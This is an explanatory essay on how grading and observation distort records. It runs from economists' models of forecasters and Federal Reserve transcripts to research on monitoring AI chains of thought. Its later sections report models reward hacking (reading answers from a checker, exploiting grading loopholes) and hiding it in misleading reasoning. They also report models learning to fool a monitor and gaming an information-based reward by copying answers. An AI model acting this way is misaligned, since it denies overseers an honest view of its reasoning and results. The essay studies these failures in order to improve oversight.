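Good forecasters never miss a boom, so anyone who forecasts a slump before a boom must be bad. A forecaster never looks worse for forecasting a boom than for forecasting a slump, and sometimes looks much better, so she will forecast a boom even when her evidence points to a slump. The company's assumption is then wrong. In the end all forecasters make the same forecast whatever their evidence, they are right only half the time, and the company can't tell the good ones from the bad.

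This is worse than what Tom did. The reasoning he wrote down was false, but he gave the answer he believed, so the examiner still got his best guess. The forecaster withholds her evidence and also gives an answer that ignores it.

Watching does this kind of harm when one kind of evidence is a much stronger sign of ability than the other. If a good forecaster also recognised at least three slumps in every four, forecasters could follow their evidence while the company watched, and the company would gain by watching. Prat points out that after an honest forecast, the company would always like to know what it was, and would learn most in the cases where only a promise not to look keeps forecasts honest.

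Only the fear of being proved wrong deters this conformity, so an employer who can easily see results can also safely watch more of the work. Prat notes that Sweden, which has perhaps the strongest freedom of information law, releases the working papers behind a public decision only after officials have carried it out. He also cites a 1992 study by Josef Lakonishok and colleagues, in which American pension funds did worse than mutual funds. Pension fund investors choose managers after hearing them explain their strategy, while mutual fund investors mostly look at yearly returns. The funds' results fit the model, though the two kinds of fund differ in other ways.

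### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee has 19 members: seven governors in Washington and the presidents of the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks. Staff had taped its meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and the members believed the tapes were then erased. In October 1993, with the Fed under pressure from Congress, most of them learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Fed agreed to publish the old transcripts and soon extended this to future meetings, with a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, the chairman, had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

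Nobody grades committee members, but future employers, politicians and bankers can judge them from a transcript. The change came as a surprise and the old transcripts survive, so researchers can compare what members said before and after they learned that outsiders would read their words.

Greenspan's committee usually voted unanimously or nearly so, which makes votes a poor guide to disagreement. Ellen Meade therefore read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and noted whether each member who spoke on policy agreed with Greenspan's proposal or wanted a higher or lower interest rate. She recorded 1,205 preferences and found far more dissent than the votes showed. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used data on the committee's deliberations to test a model in which members care about their careers, and found that publishing the transcripts had made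 members less willing to voice dissent. They added in a VoxEU column that prepared statements had replaced off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions, which may mean less real deliberation.

Prat later studied the same change with two colleagues. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before November 1993 with the four years after, following the 19 people who were members at the time. They separated two parts of each meeting. In the first, members describe the state of the economy, usually from notes they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chairman's proposal, with much less chance to prepare. The average member changed as follows:

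| Per meeting | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% | +29.9% |
| Separate statements | −10% | −15.7% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% | −29.4% |
| Numbers quoted | +53.2% | +44.6% |

The two falls in the first column could easily be due to chance, and the 9.5% rise is borderline. The changes in the policy discussion are clearer. Members made longer speeches with more figures and asked each other fewer questions.

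These averages don't prove that publication caused the change. The economy was changing too, and after 1993 the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members with different amounts of experience in the Federal Reserve. Newcomers have more to gain or lose from a transcript because outsiders know less about their ability. A recession or a change in editing should affect everyone at the same meeting similarly.

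In the discussion of the economy, newcomers responded by using more figures than their experienced colleagues and covering more topics. Hansen and colleagues call this discipline, meaning that members who expect to be judged prepare more. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke less often, kept to fewer topics and used less dissenting language, which looks like conformity. This doesn't quite repeat Meade and Stasavage's result, because Hansen and colleagues' measure of dissent, inferred from the topics members discussed, hardly changed when averaged over all members.

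To weigh the gain against the loss, Hansen and colleagues measured influence, meaning how much other members went on to talk about the topics a member had raised. Newcomers gained influence after 1993, especially over Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity. The increase in influence suggests that newcomers had more to contribute, but it can't show that the committee set better interest rates.

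The independence premise, which says that an agent can write a false record without doing the work it describes, can explain the difference between the two discussions. A member who wants to quote last month's steel orders has to look them up, or at least get an assistant to do it, while agreeing with the chairman takes no work. Publication seems to have improved the part of the display that took work to fake and spoiled the part that was easy to fake.

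### Did the real debate move elsewhere?

According to the regress argument, if outsiders judged the meeting, members would not only become more polite but would also hold the real debate elsewhere and then perform an agreed version.

In *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) model a committee whose three members are all sceptical about changing the interest rate. Each has private evidence, which is always correct if the member is competent and worthless otherwise. Suppose half of all members are competent, and the committee should change the rate only if all three have evidence in favour.

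If the committee meets in secret, the public sees only the decision. Competent members always have the same evidence, so agreement is a sign of competence. Three sceptics who change the rate must all have seen the same evidence, so the public raises its estimate of the chance that each is competent from 50% to 64%. If they leave the rate unchanged, the estimate falls to 46%. Members who care enough about their reputations will therefore sometimes change the rate when only two of them have evidence for it. Leaving the meeting ungraded can thus also distort the decision, because the public still judges members by it.

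If the public can watch the meeting, it will see any disagreement for itself, and the members have nothing to gain by distorting the decision. But they would still like to hide the disagreement, and they can do so by settling the matter over lunch beforehand and presenting a united front on the record. If all three come to lunch, the published meeting is no better for the public than a secret one. If one of them isn't invited, the decision may rest on less evidence than before, and the public usually ends up worse off than with secrecy.

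The committee does its rough work at lunch, which serves as its hidden scratch paper. In the model, this work moves out of view only once, because nobody tries to publish a transcript of the lunch.

Swank and colleagues admit that the theory is hard to test, because private meetings leave no record. They conclude from Meade's data and some anecdotes that the Fed's experience is broadly consistent with it, and that part of the deliberation seems to have moved to private meetings. But the transcripts would show less dissent whether members voiced their disagreements over lunch instead or stopped voicing them altogether.

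Some private discussion did take place. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor, Laurence Meyer, who recalled that the chairman visited each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Meyer's account doesn't show that the visits began, or became more important, because of the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues also note that the committee closely follows a 1976 open-government law, which prohibits the whole committee from meeting privately beforehand but allows conversations between two members.

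Hansen and colleagues have one piece of indirect evidence about whether the debate moved into offices and corridors. The governors share a set of buildings in Washington, so they have far more opportunity to talk privately with the chairman than the regional presidents do. If the transcripts changed mainly because debate moved into private, the changes should be smaller for the presidents. Instead, the results were stronger when the presidents were analyzed alone. This is a reason to think that much of the missing debate disappeared because some members argued less.

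### Graders that read the chain of thought by mistake

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that strong training pressure on a model's chain of thought made it less informative about misbehaviour. This was a deliberate experiment at OpenAI, which has a policy against grading chains of thought when it trains its reasoning models.

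In 2026 OpenAI found that it had broken its policy against grading chains of thought. A new automated system had detected that some of the programs that score a model's work during training had access to its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists the released models affected, which include GPT-5.4 Thinking and several smaller or faster models, but not GPT-5.5. OpenAI found no clear loss in how much the chains of thought reveal, but says it can't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

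OpenAI gave Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, an early draft to criticise. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes two main lines of evidence. First, letting the graders see the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the scores they gave. Second, scores on the tests introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which measure how well a reader can detect properties of a model's behaviour from its chain of thought, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the test score unaffected, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

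The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and says the evidence removes about 80% of the extra worry the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining worry is about effects too small or rare for these tests to detect. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned an aim of gaining power in one in a thousand of the affected samples, and the graders marked it down only in those samples. The affected samples were 1.5% of the total, so this would happen in about 15 of every million samples. The model might learn never to mention the aim, and its test score would stay the same because nothing else in its chain of thought would change. The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the training suppressed something of this kind.

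The comparison of graders can't exclude it either. Two graders that can't see the chain of thought, given slightly different instructions, might disagree about 3% of the time. An influence on 1% of scores would be indistinguishable from those disagreements. But training runs are so large that 1% may be a lot. If the run used ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, an effect on 1% of the scores in 1.5% of the run would involve 1.5 billion tokens.

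OpenAI graded chains of thought on purpose to see how much grading it takes to change them. In all but one of these experiments, it graded more samples than it had graded by accident in any released model, and the properties it was testing for didn't change. The reviewer finds this convincing for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But a habit of occasionally admitting to a bad aim might disappear much faster than tone changes.

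The review also distinguishes between readers by how much they trust OpenAI. The company added answers to the reviewer's most important questions, but it still supports some statements with evidence it hasn't shared and treats the size of its training runs as a commercial secret. A reader who suspected OpenAI of picking favourable evidence would have little reason to accept its conclusion.

Redwood Research reports that the reward function could see the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The share for GPT-5.4 Thinking was smaller, at 1.5%. An earlier, separate error affected under 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, most of them near the end of training.

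Redwood argues that a few hours of checking would probably have caught the larger error. Someone who looked at 100 random samples of what the graders received would have had about a 1 in 4,200 chance of missing an error present in 8% of them. The same check would have missed the smaller error 99% of the time. A developer could look for errors of that size by altering the chains of thought in many samples, leaving everything else unchanged, and checking whether any rewards change.

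Neither case is much evidence for or against the regress argument. Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, and that training is largely responsible, but it doesn't think these accidents were the main cause. The cases do show how hard it is to know whether anybody has graded a given level. Before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood criticised Anthropic and praised OpenAI for apparently having kept its chains of thought out of training.

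### When grading the output changes the reasoning

The regress argument assumes that grading one level of a model's writing leaves the level beneath it unchanged until that level is graded too. Drori, Marks and colleagues tested something close to this in November 2025, in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*. They penalised language models for what they wrote in their final output and never graded the chain of thought, but the chain of thought still changed.

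Penalizing only a model's output can also change its chain of thought, for two reasons. First, the model uses the same parameters to write both, so a change made for one can spread to the other. Similarly, if Tom's examiner takes off marks only when he writes "I guessed" on his answer sheet, he may get out of the habit of writing it anywhere, including on his rough sheet. Second, the chain of thought influences the output. If Tom copies his answer sheet from his rough sheet, writing "I guessed" on the rough sheet makes it more likely to end up on the answer sheet, and he will notice that candid rough sheets tend to lead to lower marks. Training reinforces whatever came before a high reward, so it reinforces chains of thought that lead to harmless-looking outputs.

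Drori, Marks and colleagues propose a remedy for each. For the first, one model writes the chain of thought and another writes the output, an arrangement they call "mind and face". For the second, they leave the output penalty out of the signal that trains the chain of thought, which they call "reward targeting". They tried both on three tasks, averaging ten runs of each kind:

- A model had to solve a puzzle and submit its answer to a checking program. The answers were random, so it could succeed reliably only by reading the answer inside the program. When its output lost marks for mentioning this, the model went on submitting correct answers but mentioned reading the program less often in its chain of thought. The two remedies together removed the effect completely and kept the reward high.
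- Another model had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and its output lost marks if it contained the derivative written out in full. The full version disappeared from the chain of thought as well. The two remedies together brought most of it back at no cost in reward.
- A third model answered questions whose correct answers were random, with a hint that gave the answer away. Its output lost marks for mentioning the hint. The model then mentioned the hint much less in its chain of thought while still using it. Both remedies together restored the mentions, but the reward fell almost to zero. Either remedy alone also kept the chain of thought informative, at a smaller cost in reward.

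The polynomial task differs from the other two. A reader of the paper objected that a model that no longer writes out the full derivative may have found another method and be hiding nothing. The researchers agreed that the penalty had changed how the model reasoned, so an honest chain of thought would change too.

All three tasks are also easy to do without much writing. The group had reported the effect on a single task in July, in *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025). Rohin Shah, one of the researchers who proposed opaque serial depth, replied that the cheat in that task probably needed little or no reasoning. The later results don't contradict this, because the models left out steps they didn't need to write down, or claimed to have used one method when they had used another. The group says its findings are compatible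 with earlier work in which models didn't obscure reasoning they had to write down to finish a task.

Training on outputs can also make a model's chain of thought more informative. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) finds that this sometimes happens unintentionally when a model is rewarded only for answers that a program can check. The gains seem to come partly from the model coming to reason in a narrower, more predictable way. They were negligible when the training tasks were too hard, and allowing longer texts in training could reduce them even when it improved the model's answers.

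A developer who grades only outputs can't assume that the chain of thought will stay the same. It may become more or less informative depending on how the outputs are graded. In the experiments where it became less informative, the grader penalized outputs that revealed something the model had to do to succeed.

### Making a true record pay

Developers can also try to remove the mismatch premise, that the most rewarded record is not a true one. The simplest way is to read the chain of thought without rewarding it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* argues that ordinary training then teaches a model that its chain of thought is a private space where it can think anything without punishment. Training also favours reasoning that helps produce a good answer, so the useful steps tend to appear where a monitor can read them. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that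 read the chain of thought did better in practical settings than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer chains of thought usually revealed more. But rewards for the output can still spill over into a chain of thought that is not itself rewarded.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, propose to reward the chain of thought after all, for how much it tells a reader about the output. They use mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. With X for the question, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output, the quantity they want to increase is

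I(O; Z | X),

the information that the chain of thought carries about the output beyond what the question already reveals.

If this value is zero, reading the chain of thought can't help anyone detect cheating in the output. A value above zero doesn't guarantee that it will, because a chain of thought might reveal which variable names a program will use without indicating whether the program cheats. For any particular property Y of the output, such as cheating, Anwar and colleagues prove that the chain of thought can raise a perfect reader's accuracy by at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)). To gain 20 percentage points, the reader needs at least 0.02 units of information about cheating itself.

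To turn this into a reward, they have the model answer each question 16 times, with a new chain of thought each time. The reward for one attempt depends on

log P(output, given its own chain of thought) − log (average P(output) over all 16 chains of thought).

Suppose an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.05 after each of the other fifteen. The average is about 0.097, so the output is about 8.3 times as likely after its own chain of thought, and the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.1. If the output is equally likely after all 16, as when the model's answer is effectively fixed before it starts writing, the two terms are equal and the reward is zero. The method doesn't require anyone to label bad outputs.

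Anwar and colleagues tested the effect of grading displayed reasoning on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a programming task, a program could pass by storing the answers to the two visible tests. In a set of hard mathematics problems, the checker accepted any negative number as correct. In the third task, the model had to translate theorems into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and got full marks for anything that compiled, including a trivial statement unrelated to the theorem. A second model read each chain of thought for signs of cheating, and in some runs the first model received a higher reward when the second found none.

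Even when only the task was rewarded, the models came to write misleading chains of thought on the mathematics and Lean tasks, giving sensible steps and then exploiting the loophole. Adding the reward for satisfying the monitor made this worse on all three tasks. On the programming task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 training steps, then learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

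With the information reward added, the model stopped cheating on the programming task and never started cheating on the mathematics task. On the Lean task it cheated less than before but didn't stop. The monitor's final accuracy on the first two tasks was close to what Anwar and colleagues got when they used the true labels to reward the model directly whenever the monitor judged it correctly.

The method works here because an honest answer can earn both rewards, while cheating makes it hard to earn both. A model that is going to answer −7 earns the information reward only if its chain of thought makes −7 predictable, and a monitor that can predict −7 is likely to flag it.

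Anwar and colleagues also had another model rate the finished chains of thought from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely they set out the reasoning that leads to the answer:

| What training rewarded | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| The task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| The task, satisfying the monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

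On the mathematics task, most of the improvement in these ratings came from the reward for satisfying the monitor, which also trained the model to fool it. A chain of thought can evidently look complete and still mislead. Ratings for how easy the text was to follow were above 3.9 in every case, so they don't distinguish honest models from ones that cheat.

An obvious way to game the information reward is to copy the answer into the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues trained a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, on hard science questions and told it in some runs how the grading worked. When they didn't, 3.8% of its chains of thought contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when they told the model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable, and to 26.0% when they described the formula and how to exploit it. The model deliberately tried to exploit the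 grading in only about 1% of attempts, though in one it wrote that a matching answer "yields high MI". Copying does little to raise the reward if the model would give the same answer after its other chains of thought. Anwar and colleagues see no meaningful difference in the information scores, although the estimate was about a quarter higher in the runs with the most copying.

The reward may also make the answers worse. Under the ordinary instructions, the model trained with it got 81.6% of the science questions right, compared with 91.4% for a model trained on the task alone. The gap almost vanished when the grading was explained.

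A model could in theory satisfy the formula with a private code that predicts its output but no outsider can read. Anwar and colleagues didn't generally find this. They point out that the best monitor for such a code would be a copy of the model, since it could predict the output from the code. That copy would still have to be willing and able to recognise cheating.

A more basic limit is that the mathematics assumes the monitor is looking for a property visible in the output, such as a negative number or a program full of stored answers. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis applies when the monitor is looking for a property of the process behind the output.

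Tom's guess is part of the process that produced his answer. Suppose his examiner gives all 10 marks for working whenever a colleague could predict his answer from the page. "I judged by eye that the third shape is largest" would get full marks, and so would a false set of areas in which the third shape comes out largest. As when she gave full marks to every description, he will admit the guess but have no reason to use the textbook method. If she again deducts marks for admitting a guess, he will go back to handing in the false areas, because a colleague could still predict his answer from them.
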